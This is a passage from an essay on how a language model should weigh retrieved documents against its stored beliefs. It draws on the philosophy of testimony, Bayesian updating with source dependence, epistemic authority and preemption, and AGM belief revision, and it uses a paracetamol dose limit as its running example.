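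The reasons Lackey requires a hearer to have are fairly easy to find. In *on testimony*, an interview with Marshall, she sorts them by context (an astronomy lecture deserves more trust than an astrology lecture), by kind of report (the time of day deserves more trust than a UFO sighting), and by kind of speaker (accountants are reliable about taxes, and politicians in mid-campaign are unreliable about their opponents' characters). A model can often judge the context and the kind of report even when a page has no named author.

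Faulkner agrees that the hearer needs reasons, but holds that testimony proper passes on knowledge that somebody already has. Lackey's best-known counterexample is a creationist teacher, Stella, who accurately teaches her pupils about evolution although she doesn't believe in it. The pupils seem to learn something that Stella doesn't know. Faulkner replies that somebody further back in the chain knows it, and that this person's knowledge explains the pupils' knowledge. A machine-written page that faithfully repeats a regulator's limit would pass on knowledge in the same way, whether or not the program believes anything. If the program had made up its figure, there would be no knowledge to pass on. A reader could still treat a program with a good record like a thermometer, as Faulkner treats a speaker whose words are reliable although her beliefs are not. He regards Lackey's dualism as a more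 sophisticated reductionism, since a reductionist can also require that the source be reliable, but the label matters little to somebody deciding whether to believe a page.

Suppose a search returns an unfamiliar health website that gives the paracetamol limit as 3 g, with no author or date. A hybrid rule would let the model use its stored knowledge to judge what sort of site this is and how people usually come to be right or wrong about such things. That knowledge would be enough for the model to believe a pharmacy's page about its own opening hours, since pharmacies know when they are open and gain little by misreporting it. For the dose limit, the model should look for more evidence, such as a link to a regulator's page or a product label that it can open and read. Fricker would add that a statement needs more checking the more it matters whether it is true. If the model finds no such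 evidence, it has no good reason to give up its own figure of 4 g because of this website. It could still mention the 3 g figure, but should then attribute it to the site.

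## Weighing a report by source reliability and prior confidence

Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about when a hearer is justified in believing a report, but both treat it as a yes-or-no question. Bayesians ask how much the report should change the hearer's credence. An unfamiliar website that gives the paracetamol limit as 3 g can then raise a reader's credence in that figure without being decisive. The drawback is that the reader has to assign numbers to the site's reliability and to their own prior confidence.

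### The odds formula

Call H the claim that the daily limit is 3 g, and R the event that a leaflet gives it as 3 g. P(H) is the reader's credence in H before seeing the leaflet. P(H | R), where the bar means "given", is the credence the reader should have afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(H | R) = P(H) × P(R | H) / P(R)

The same equation holds for not-H, the claim that the limit is some other figure. Dividing the equation for H by the equation for not-H gives the odds form:

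P(H | R) / P(not-H | R) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not-H)]

The total probability of the evidence, P(R), cancels out, as in the worked example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022). This helps because few people know how often leaflets in general would give 3 g.

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1. The left side of the formula is the odds of H after the report. On the right, P(H) / P(not-H) is the prior odds, which express how confident the reader was before the report. The other factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the leaflet would give 3 g if that is the limit, divided by the probability that it would give 3 g if that isn't the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes it as the degree to which a hypothesis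 beats its negation as a predictor of the data. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, inverts this ratio for witnesses and calls the result a kind of "lie factor".

In MIT's example, 0.5% of people have a disease. A test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds that a patient has the disease by about 50, but those odds started at 1 to 199, so they end at only about 1 to 4. A patient who tests positive is still probably healthy, even though the test is good.

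### Where a source's errors fall

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.90 that the limit is 4 g, 0.05 that it is 3 g, and 0.05 that it is some other value. It then reads that the limit is 3 g in a leaflet from a source that is right 80% of the time. The prior odds of 3 g are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19.

The numerator of the likelihood ratio is the probability that the source reports 3 g if the limit is 3 g, which is 0.80. The denominator is the probability that it reports 3 g if the limit is something else. The source is wrong 20% of the time, so if its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong values, it reports each one with probability 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.02, or 40, and the odds become 40 to 19. The model should now be about 68% confident that the limit is 3 g.

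But 3 g may be a common mistake, since a careless writer could easily take Tylenol's limit for one product as the limit for the drug. If half the source's errors are "3 g", it reports 3 g with probability 0.10 when the limit is something else. The likelihood ratio then falls to 8, the odds become 8 to 19, and the credence that the limit is 3 g is about 30%.

| Daily limit | Before the leaflet | After, if errors fall evenly on ten values | After, if half the errors are "3 g" |
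|---|---|---|---|
| 4 g | 90% | 30.5% | 66.7% |
| 3 g | 5% | 67.8% | 29.6% |
| Other | 5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

The source is right 80% of the time in both columns, but the model should switch to 3 g in one and keep 4 g in the other. So reliability and the prior together don't determine the answer. A source that was right 95% of the time, but made half its errors by writing "3 g", would have a likelihood ratio of 38, slightly lower than that of the 80% source whose errors are scattered.

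A source that makes one particular mistake more often than others is also better evidence when it reports something else. If half its errors are "3 g" and the rest are spread evenly over nine other values, it would mistakenly report "5 g" only about 1% of the time when the limit was 4 g. It would therefore be 72 times as likely to report "5 g" if the limit were 5 g as if it were 4 g.

### Miracles and lottery tickets

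In his essay on miracles, Hume made an early attempt to weigh testimony against the improbability of what it reports. He argued that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood "would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". Under this rule, a reader compares the chance that such testimony is false with the chance that the event happened, and rejects the less probable one.

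Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, gives a case where Hume's reasoning works. A genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time. The test is far more likely to be wrong than a given person is to have the condition, so Hume would reject a positive result. He would be right, because only about one positive in 1,002 is true. Millican credits him with spotting what psychologists now call the base rate fallacy, which is ignoring how rare something was to begin with.

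Hume's maxim fails badly for lotteries. Suppose a newspaper reports the winning number in a draw of 1,000 tickets, and its clerk gets the number right 99% of the time. If the holder of ticket 718 reads that 718 has won, she should be 99% confident that she won. For the report to be false, her ticket must have lost and the clerk must have made an error and printed 718, at random, out of 999 wrong numbers. The probability of all that is 0.001%, compared with 0.099% for a true report that she won. Yet under Hume's maxim she should not believe the report, because the 1% chance of an error is greater than the 0.1% chance of winning.

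Richard Price, who had prepared Bayes's theorem for publication, made this reply in Hume's lifetime. He observed that people believe wildly improbable things every day because a newspaper reports them, and that they are mostly right to. He concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth", and that if honest testimony is right nine times in ten, whatever it reports has a probability of nine in ten.

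That goes too far, as Earman shows in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) with two examples from the mathematician Laplace. An urn holds a thousand numbers, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that number 79 was drawn. If the witness's errors are random, Price's answer is correct and the probability that 79 was drawn is 90%. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness reports white, the probability that the ball is white is less than 1%. This is because every wrong report about a black ball must be "white", the only other color, while wrong reports about a number are spread over 999 possibilities. Laplace adds that a motive can have a similar effect. If the witness has bet on 79 and would name it in one of every nine lies, the probability that 79 was drawn falls from 90% to 7.5%.

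The paracetamol leaflet with scattered errors is like the numbered urn, and the leaflet with a familiar mistake is more like the black and white balls. If the reader thought all eleven values equally probable beforehand, Price's rule gives exactly 80% for the scattered errors. A model that knows nothing about the drug could therefore use the source's reliability as its credence. Already knowing something about paracetamol lowers the figure from 80% to 68%.

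Millican corrects the maxim by comparing the event's prior probability with the probability of a false report of *that particular event*. This gives the right verdict on both leaflets. If the errors are scattered, a false "3 g" has a probability of 2%, which is below the prior of 5%, so we should believe the report. If 3 g is the familiar mistake, the probability is 10%, which is above the prior, so we should reject it. Under Hume's original maxim, we would reject both reports, because the source's 20% error rate is higher than the prior.

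Millican also separates two meanings of "right 80% of the time". It can mean that the source has an 80% chance of reporting the true value, whatever that value is, which is the figure the calculation needs. It can also mean that 80% of the source's "3 g" reports are true, but that share is what the reader is trying to find out. In one of his examples, a newspaper prints the correct result of a daily draw 97% of the time, whichever of four outcomes occurs. When it prints the most common outcome, it is right 99.99% of the time. When it prints the rarest, which is a million times less common, it is right less than 0.01% of the time. A website's overall accuracy score could likewise average over reports that are almost always right and reports that are almost always wrong.

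Hume set "uniform experience" against the testimony for a miracle. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, objects, much as Coady did, that most of this experience is itself testimony. Palonen imagines many witnesses who each report an ordinary event and one who reports an unusual event. The reader has to learn from these reports both how rare the unusual event is and how often witnesses err. As the ordinary reports pile up, the probability that the unusual event happened approaches one half, not zero. The ordinary reports are evidence that unusual events are rare, but also that witnesses seldom err, and the two effects cancel.

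The result assumes that people misreport unusual events no more often than ordinary ones, an assumption Hume would have rejected. It also concerns separate events, such as draws from an urn. A thousand labels that give 4 g for one drug, however, all describe the same fact, so if they are independent, a single label that gives 3 g is almost certainly wrong.

### Independent reports and copies

Likelihood ratios multiply when sources are independent. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, define a source as independent if, once we know whether a claim is true, other sources' reports don't change the probability of what it will report about that claim. Suppose the model finds a second leaflet that also gives 3 g, is independent of the first, and is just as prone to that mistake. The odds for 3 g rise from 8:19 to 64:19, and the credence in it rises from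 30% to 77%.

Earman shows that enough independent witnesses can make any claim as probable as one likes, provided that its prior probability isn't zero and that each witness is more likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. The witnesses needn't be reliable in the ordinary sense. Someone who reports a miracle 70% of the time when one happens and 60% of the time when none does is nearly useless as a lone witness, but enough such witnesses would be convincing.

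If a second website copies its figure from the leaflet, it will give 3 g whether or not 3 g is right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 30%. Even a 50% chance that the site copied lowers the ratio from 8 to about 1.6 (0.90 / 0.55), and the credence then rises only to about 41%.

Authors can also fail to be independent without reading each other. If two writers both misunderstand Tylenol's page, they will make the same mistake, and their agreement shows only that they used the same page. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) describe another consequence of dependence in *When is an example a counterexample?*. Ann reports that the coin in one box shows tails, and Bob reports the same of a coin in another box. Charles, who is more reliable than either, then reports that Ann's coin shows heads. This gives a reason to doubt Bob only if his report was connected with Ann's. Similarly,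 if a regulator's page shows that one health website is wrong about ibuprofen, a model should lower its confidence in another site's figure for paracetamol only if it thinks the two sites draw on the same material.

Search results often repeat the same information. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of question answering over long documents, examined 48 questions whose answer appears on more than one page. For about half of them, the top five search results included both the original page and a copy. A model that treated every passage as independent evidence would be overconfident on such questions.

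Many pages report what someone else has decided or found, and how reliably they do so limits the strength of their evidence. Suppose a website reports that the FDA has cut the limit to 3 g. An actual FDA decision would settle the matter. But if the site would carry such a story with probability 0.90 when it was true and 0.03 when it was false, the story can multiply the odds by at most 30. With prior odds of 1 to 19, this yields a credence of about 61%, however authoritative the FDA is. Opening the FDA's own page would remove the cap of 30.

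### Documents that share an origin with the training data

The same reasoning applies to a document and the model's own weights. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.90 in 4 g because its training text included drug labels and the NHS's page, and a search now returns the NHS's page. If the model treated the page as an independent source with scattered errors, it would multiply odds of 9 to 1 by 40 and become 99.7% confident. But the page already contributed to those 9 to 1 odds, so its likelihood ratio should now be close to 1 and the credence should stay near 90%. The agreement mostly confirms that the model remembered the page correctly.

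A document that disagrees with the model can add as little new evidence as one that agrees, even though it seems more informative. If a page that gives 3 g was in the training text, the model's 5% credence in 3 g already takes that page into account, so reading it again is no reason to go to 68%. The same is true of a new page that repeats an old one.

The document's figure and the model's stored figure may also come from the same source, such as a single drug label, and differ because someone copied it wrongly. In that case neither figure reflects separate research on liver damage, and the model has to judge which copy is accurate. The number of copies does matter here, because a hundred websites that each took 4 g directly from the label are good evidence of what is printed on it.

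This assumes that training left the model with roughly the right credences, and training is not an exact Bayesian calculation. The weights may have kept almost nothing of a page that appeared once among trillions of tokens, so reading it again may supply evidence the model had effectively lost. A model also usually can't tell which pages were in its training text, though the publication date helps somewhat. A regulator's notice published after training ended can't have influenced the weights, and if it reports a new decision, it should get its full likelihood ratio. But a health website's article from the same week may only be paraphrasing a page from ten years ago.

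### Priors, calibration and cost

The most common objection to Bayesian reasoning is that it requires a prior but doesn't supply one. The 5% prior for 3 g was an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. With scattered errors, a reader who started at 1% should end at 29%, and one who started at 20% should end at 91%.

Bayesians reply that such disagreements shrink as evidence accumulates. After a second independent leaflet with scattered errors, the same two readers would be at 94% and above 99%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people with different priors can often agree on the likelihoods, so they can at least use the formula to see what they disagree about. Both points are reasonable, but a model answering a question about paracetamol may have only one document, so its prior matters a great deal. The natural choice for that prior is the probability the model would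 give each answer without the document.

That probability is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The model that Pham Van and Tran questioned without documents gave about as many wrong answers as right ones, so it should have been about 50% confident on average. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in 4 g, but its answers at this level are right only 60% of the time. If the remaining 40% is split evenly between 3 g and the other values, the prior for 3 g is 20%. The leaflet with the familiar mistake then raises the probability of 3 g to 67%, and the model should change its answer. If the model used its reported confidence instead, it would calculate 30% and wrongly keep 4 g, even though it applied the formula correctly.

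Developers can measure a model's calibration by asking it thousands of questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with its results, then correct for the difference. A source's reliability is harder to measure. A tester can count how often a website is right, but Earman warns that such frequencies depend on the group chosen. For example, religious enthusiasts in general may be poor witnesses to miracles, while a subgroup determined to expose false miracles may be quite good. Similarly, a website could be right 80% of the time about medicine, 95% about painkillers and 60% about anything its sponsor sells. Few sites have published enough dose limits for anyone to measure how their errors are distributed.

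This makes figures such as 29.6% look falsely precise. *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* (Vanderburgh, 2005) begins its defence of Hume against Earman with Aristotle's remark that an educated person looks only for as much precision as the subject allows. Often, though, a rough judgement is enough for the formula. With prior odds of 1 to 19, 3 g becomes more likely than not when the likelihood ratio is above 19. For a source that is right 80% of the time, that happens if fewer than about a fifth of its errors are "3 g". The model therefore only needs to know roughly how common a mistake "3 g" is for paracetamol, and it may well have learned that from its training.

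The last objection is that weighing reports this way takes too much computation. Checking a single dose limit takes a few multiplications, but beliefs are connected, and thirty yes-or-no claims have more than a billion possible combinations. Bovens and Hartmann reduce the work with Bayesian networks, which record only which claims depend directly on which others. They accept that their approach needs more information than logic-based theories of belief revision, but think that being sensitive to degrees of reliability justifies this. A fixed rule, such as always following the document, takes even less computation, but a reasoner who weighs each case with accurate numbers can expect to do at least as well. A normative model can also be correct even if nobody carries out the full calculation.

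### Trust as a starting probability

In Bayesian terms, reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree partly about how reliable to assume an unknown source is. An anti-reductionist could start by assuming that it is right 80% of the time, with scattered errors, so an anonymous page would raise the probability of 3 g from 5% to 68%. A strict reductionist would start with a likelihood ratio of 1, treating the page as equally likely to say 3 g whether or not that is true, and would leave the probability at 5% until there was evidence about who wrote the page.

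Bovens and Hartmann offer a compromise for a reader who knows only that a source is better than a coin and worse than perfect. They treat every degree of reliability between the two as equally probable and average the results. For the leaflet, their formula gives about 16%. (If the surprising report also counts against the source, as it should in a full Bayesian calculation, the figure is about 10%. People seem to revise their trust in a similar way: Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model of the process in an experiment.)

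A reader's initial trust in a source matters less once the reader can check some of its claims. Suppose an author is either reliable, and right 80% of the time, or guesses at random among eleven possible values. Each claim that checks out multiplies the odds that the author is reliable by 8.8. A reader who began 1% confident that the author is reliable would be 87% confident after three successful checks.

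The two sides also disagree about where trust may come from, which the odds formula does not capture because it works with any starting credence, however the reader came by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Owen, Sobel and Goldman as philosophers whose Bayesian analyses help reductionists explain how a hearer can acquire positive reasons. Price, who was not a reductionist, used the same mathematics and held, much like Reid, that people trust testimony mainly because a regard for truth is part of human nature.

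The disagreement returns when the only available checks are other reports, as they are for a model trained on text. Palonen assumes from the start that witnesses are wrong at most 20% of the time, so the reader in Palonen's model doesn't learn from testimony alone that they are reliable. Without that limit, the same uniform reports would fit equally well with a world in which the "unusual" event happens every time and every witness gets it wrong. A reader who has only reports must therefore start by assuming that witnesses are more likely to be right than wrong. An anti-reductionist would say that the reader is entitled to this assumption, while a reductionist would ask what the reader has observed that supports it.

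## Letting an authority's word replace one's own reasons

On the Bayesian view, a reader's prior confidence always counts for something, however good the source. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski disagrees when the source is an epistemic authority, meaning someone the reader conscientiously judges more likely than herself to get the truth. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski summarises her preemption thesis, that an authority's belief is a reason that replaces the reader's other reasons on the matter and "is not simply added to them". If a drug regulator is a language model's authority on doses, and the regulator's page gives the paracetamol limit as 3 g, the model should answer 3 g and not count its stored figure of 4 g as even a small reason to hesitate.

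Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, separates two demands in this thesis. The first is that the reader adopt the authority's view and degree of confidence, and the second is that she stop using her own reasons to support that view. She could meet the first without the second, for instance by agreeing with the regulator partly because of a study she has read herself.

### Raz's model and the track-record argument

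Zagzebski modelled the thesis on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if obeying would help the other person act on the reasons that already apply to her better than working them out for herself would. Zagzebski applied this to belief, holding that a reader may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by adopting that person's beliefs than by trying to figure things out alone.

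Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that a command can create a reason to act, but an expert can't create a reason to believe in the same way. A law that everyone must drive on the left gives people a reason to do so that they didn't have before. But if an expert has no good reason for her belief, her word gives others only a misleading reason to share it. A drug regulator both makes rules and gives expert judgments. When it sets a limit of 4 g, that becomes the official limit, but setting it doesn't make 4 g safe.

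The main argument for preemption also comes from Raz. Suppose you must decide whether to sell some shares, and all you know about your adviser is that she is right more often than you are. If you always follow her, your rate of mistakes falls to hers. If you treat her advice as one strong reason among others, you will sometimes overrule her, and in those cases you will do worse.

Suppose, for example, that an authority answers 95% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, a hearer answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 320 questions. The authority is right on 285 of these, or about 89%, and the hearer on 35. If the hearer always follows the authority, she gets 950 answers right. If she instead keeps her own answer in a randomly chosen quarter of their disagreements, she gets about 888 right.

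Raz's conclusion holds for this hearer, but her own opinion is still evidence. The authority's answer is right 98% of the time when she agrees with it and 89% when she doesn't, so her disagreement is usually too weak to change the answer. It may be stronger on a particular question. If she is 99% confident, her confidence is well calibrated, and the authority disagrees, the odds are 99 to 19 in her favour, which makes her about 84% likely to be right. The track-record argument therefore works for someone who knows only the two averages, but it doesn't show that she should ignore what she knows about a particular question.

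The result changes if the authority has already taken full account of the hearer's evidence. Once we know the authority's answer, the hearer's view adds nothing, just as a web page that copied its figure from a leaflet adds nothing to the leaflet. The authority is right 95% of the time whether or not the hearer agrees. (The hearer and the authority would agree more often than before, on about 72% of the questions, because the authority has used her evidence too.) In this case, preemption follows from the odds formula.

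Keren accepts preemption but thinks that Raz's argument for it fails for beliefs, because a believer can also suspend judgement. In the example with independent errors, a hearer who suspends judgement in every disagreement makes 15 mistakes instead of 50 but leaves 320 questions open. Which policy is better depends on the scoring. Under Pham Van and Tran's rule, following the authority scores 900 and suspending scores 650. If a wrong answer loses nine points instead of one, following scores 500 and suspending scores 530. But if the authority has already used the hearer's evidence, disagreement is no sign that the authority is mistaken, and suspending gains nothing under either rule.

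Being more reliable than the hearer isn't enough to make someone an authority. Keren imagines Al, who is very likely to be wrong about something, and Sue, a sophomore who is slightly less likely to be wrong. Al has no better option than to believe Sue, but he still isn't justified in believing her. Likewise, a poor website isn't an authority on a drug just because the model is even less reliable on the subject.

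### Deriving preemption from defeat

Constantin and Grundmann give a more promising argument in *Epistemic Authority*. They claim that when an authority believes something, a layperson typically gains a reason to believe it too, and also a reason to think the authority has evaluated her evidence better than she has. The second reason undercuts her evidence, so she should no longer rely on it directly.

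In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann explains the reasoning with the example of Sara, a pupil who learns from her teacher that, according to Einstein, two events aren't always either simultaneous or not simultaneous. Her everyday experience seems to refute this, but Einstein had that kind of experience too and was much better at judging what it showed. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, her credence will differ at least slightly from his. That will most likely make it irrational, because she will have counted some evidence twice, used evidence he would reject, or weighed the evidence badly.

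The argument is valid, but Grundmann says its second premise holds only under three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. He thinks laypeople usually meet these conditions, but any of them could fail with paracetamol. The user may have told the model that she weighs 45 kg, which the people who wrote the label could not know. A manufacturer may have chosen 3 g partly to avoid lawsuits. Competent experts might also read the same studies of liver damage and settle on different limits.

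### Objections from pilots, allies and bad communities

Jäger's first objection is that authorities don't know everything. He retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński eventually followed him. Jäger suspects that the instructor had never considered the trainee's reasons, which seem to have been good. If so, this resembles the case with independent errors. Following the instructor may still have been wise, but Bocheński's calculations should have left him less confident in the instructor's plan than if he had made none.

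Constantin and Grundmann reply that a question falls outside an authority's domain if the layperson has an equally good method of answering it. An astronomer may predict that a comet will be visible tonight, but anyone can look at the sky. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would then lose her authority on the question even when a layperson looks up and sees the comet she predicted. This result is awkward for a definition of authority but may be harmless in practice, since a model that can check a sum doesn't need to defer about it.

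Another objection, which Jäger attributes to Katherine Dormandy, is that a hearer's own good reason together with an authority's word can support a belief better than the authority's word alone. Preemptionists answer that the authority has probably used the same reason already, so the hearer would be counting it twice. Jäger doubts this, because "the study shows *p*" and "the authority believes *p*, partly because of the study" are different reasons. But different reasons can still carry the same information. In the numerical example, agreement raises the probability from 95% to 98% if the hearer's and the authority's errors are independent, so Dormandy is right about such cases. If the authority has already used the hearer's evidence, the probability stays at 95%, and the charge of double counting is correct.

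Jäger also argues that good teachers help pupils see which of their own reasons were sound and where the others went wrong, rather than wanting pupils to discard those reasons. This matters more for a user who asks why the limit is 4 g than for one who only wants the number.

Lackey objects that someone raised among white supremacists will probably choose authorities who share their views, and under preemption she must then set aside the reasons that might have corrected her. Jäger replies that the people she chooses are not better informed, so they were never authorities on a definition that requires real superiority. He admits that this doesn't help the person who has picked them. A language model has a similar difficulty, because it learned which sources to respect from the same text that supplied its other beliefs. Lackey also raises the problem of predatory experts, who abuse the trust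 that expertise brings. Jäger's example is Larry Nassar, the USA Gymnastics doctor who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. A patient who stops using her own reasons has less protection against such a man.

### Four thousand pills an hour

Suppose, in Zagzebski's example, that a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. The patient should surely refuse, but Lackey argues that preemption leaves him no reason to, since the doctor's word has replaced his other reasons. Zagzebski answers that he can stop judging the doctor to be an authority. Grundmann defends preemption but doesn't think she can give this answer, because the patient would be relying on the reasons that the doctor's word had replaced. Similarly, if a colleague warns you that red lamps are lighting some widgets, you can't refute her by noticing again that the widgets look red.

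Grundmann replies that an expert's word preempts only reasons from the expert's field. The patient can still use logic, knowledge from other fields, and information about what other experts think. He would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors often wrote them, so this doctor's view is probably rare. Similarly, ordinary physics gives a listener reason to doubt a forecaster who predicts a rain of potatoes. Grundmann finds such reasons for doubting six of the eight outrageous claims he examines.

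The other two include a version of the pills case in which the patient lives in an isolated community and knows nothing about other doctors. Grundmann concedes that it could then be rational to take the 4,000 pills, although with so much at stake the patient might need a second opinion first. He adds that experts often say true things that sound absurd. For example, in the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that has no car behind it, and the player may then switch to the third. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

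This is a good reason not to trust a feeling of absurdity very far when an expert disagrees, but it isn't a reason to ignore the feeling. A reader who weighs all the evidence doesn't need a special exception for the pill case. She can doubt that 4,000 pills an hour is good medicine because the doctor is much more likely to be joking, ill or misheard than to be right.

Documents can also contain misprints, which don't reflect the authority's judgement. If a regulator's page gave the limit as 4,000 g instead of 4,000 mg, a model could reject it on Grundmann's terms, because nobody can swallow 8,000 tablets in a day. A misprint of 40 g would be harder to reject on those terms, because swallowing 80 tablets is physically possible. Only medical knowledge rules out that dose, and the regulator's word is supposed to preempt that knowledge.

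Here a model is better placed than the isolated patient, because much of its medical knowledge is a record of what labels, textbooks and health services have published. Grundmann treats that as evidence about what other experts think, so the model can still use it, provided it can tell the experts' statements from the forum posts it learned alongside them. Under preemption, the model then mostly has to decide which experts to follow.

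### Adding the authority's word to everything else

The main rival to preemption is the total-evidence view. On this view, an authority's word is strong evidence, but the hearer should add it to her other evidence and believe whatever all of it together supports.

Grundmann, in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, argues that the total-evidence view can't explain a certain kind of doubt. Judith does a calculation perfectly, then learns that she has probably taken a drug that impairs her reasoning. She should lose confidence in her result. But her premises still prove it, and adding a fact about the drug doesn't weaken the proof, so Grundmann concludes that the news must stop her from relying on the proof at all. A defender of the total-evidence view could reply that Judith should weigh the fact that she *arrived at* a certain answer, which is poor evidence if she was drugged.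 The odds formula then gives the right result, although it no longer treats her as someone who can simply see what her premises prove. Grundmann's fullest defence of preemption, in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), is based on this kind of defeat.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the total-evidence view to people who consult AI systems. He argues that some systems in narrow fields may qualify as authorities, but that people shouldn't let a system's output replace their own reasons. Users can't easily see how such a system reached its answer, and its good record may persuade them that it has already considered whatever they know. Under his rule, users defer by default, but withhold or revisit deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority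 disagrees, or they have independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

When a model reads a document, the AI system becomes the one that may defer. The four exceptions still apply. A model should hesitate if a cardiology society's page gives a paracetamol limit in passing, if the site has published wrong doses before, if another regulator disagrees, or if the user has mentioned a liver condition. Lange's worry about opacity applies differently, because a regulator's page often gives its date and sometimes its reasons, while the model usually can't list the evidence behind its own 4 g limit. That makes the last exception hard to apply, since the model has to judge whether the regulator considered evidence that the model can't identify.

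Lange's rule is also closer to Grundmann's than their names suggest. Under both, the reader defers by default, with an exception for evidence that the authority may not have had. They differ over evidence that the authority did have, which Lange would let the reader weigh again.

### A regulator's label and an encyclopedia page

Whether a model should replace its stored figure with a document's therefore depends largely on whether the people who produced the document had already used the evidence for the stored figure.

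A regulator that approves a drug label has probably already considered the evidence behind a model's own belief about the dose limit. Regulators examine trials and reports of harm, including some that never appear in public. Most of what a model has stored about dose limits comes from earlier labels and pages that repeat them, and a regulator changing a limit knows the old one. If a current label gives 3 g for the same product and patients, the model's memory of 4 g is hardly any evidence against it.

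An encyclopedia page is different because its editors, however careful, work from a selection of published sources and may never have seen some of those behind the model's figure. Their typical mistakes, such as misreading a table or applying one product's limit to the whole drug, have little to do with what the model has stored. So the model's stored figure of 4 g is some evidence that the page is wrong, and the model should weigh it. The model could still have good reason to believe the page, for example if the page cites a recent decision that the model can open and read.

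The label's date can reverse this, because a label from 2010 can't take account of a study from 2020, and a model that has stored the study's result has evidence the regulator lacked. A regulator may also be an authority on one line of a label but not another. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) argues that authority on a particular question, unlike general expertise, depends on how well founded the person's belief about that question is. For example, a regulator that has spent years on the dose limit may have taken the sodium content straight from the manufacturer.

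### A behavioural test

If a model treats a source as a preemptive authority, its final answer should not vary with the strength of its prior. A tester can check this by first asking yes-or-no questions without any document and recording the model's confidence in each answer. The tester then supplies a page from the authority that gives the opposite answer, asks again, and records the probability the model now gives the page's answer. For a source that is right 95% of the time, the two views predict the following.

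| Model's prior confidence in its own answer | Probability of the page's answer, if the model preempts | Probability of the page's answer, if the model weighs the two as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 70% | 95% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% | 68% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 95% | 16% |

The tester needs the model's probabilities, or questions on which the model is very confident, to tell whether it weighs the page against its own prior or preempts. If the prior is below 95%, a model that weighs them will always choose the page's answer, just as a model that preempts would.

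Finding that a model's prior doesn't affect its answers when it reads the regulator's page isn't enough to show preemption, because a model that repeats whatever is in its context would give the same result. The tester should run the same questions with an anonymous forum post in place of the page. If the model preempts, its prior should affect its answers with the post but not with the page. The tester also has to make clear that the page is genuine, since anyone can type a regulator's name at the top of a document, and a confident model might reasonably treat the page as a forgery.

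A model that passes this test isn't necessarily reasoning well, since it may let the regulator's word replace its own reasons when it should weigh the two together. A more informative test would keep the regulator's name and change only what the page reveals about the evidence. On one page, the regulator would explain that it had reviewed the studies behind the old 4 g limit and replaced that limit. The other page would predate those studies. An ideal reasoner's prior belief should barely affect its answer when it reads the first page, but should clearly affect it when it reads the second.

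## Giving up as few beliefs as possible

Someone who accepts a document's claim often has to give up other beliefs. For example, a person who accepts that the daily limit for paracetamol is 3 g must stop believing a dosing chart that allows eight 500 mg tablets (4 g) a day. The theory of belief revision covers these further changes. Its standard version, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

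AGM represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences. Each sentence is either in the set or not, with no degrees of confidence, and the set contains everything that follows logically from its members. Nobody has worked out all the consequences of her beliefs, so Isaac Levi interprets the set as what a reasoner is committed to believing, whether or not she has thought of it (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006).

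### Three operations and six postulates

Expansion adds a sentence to the reasoner's beliefs and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence and removes enough others to keep the result consistent. Expansion isn't enough when the new sentence contradicts an old one, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence in the language, and the reasoner would be committed to believing them all.

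The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations. If K is the set of beliefs and p is the new sentence, then

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

In words, the reasoner contracts by not-p, which makes room for p, and then expands by p. AGM sets six basic postulates for the result:

- **Closure:** the new set contains everything that follows from it.
- **Success:** the new set contains p.
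- **Inclusion:** the new set contains nothing except what follows from the old beliefs together with p.
- **Vacuity:** if p doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the reasoner adds it and gives up nothing.
- **Consistency:** the new set is consistent, unless p contradicts itself.
- **Extensionality:** if two sentences are logically equivalent, revising by either has the same result.

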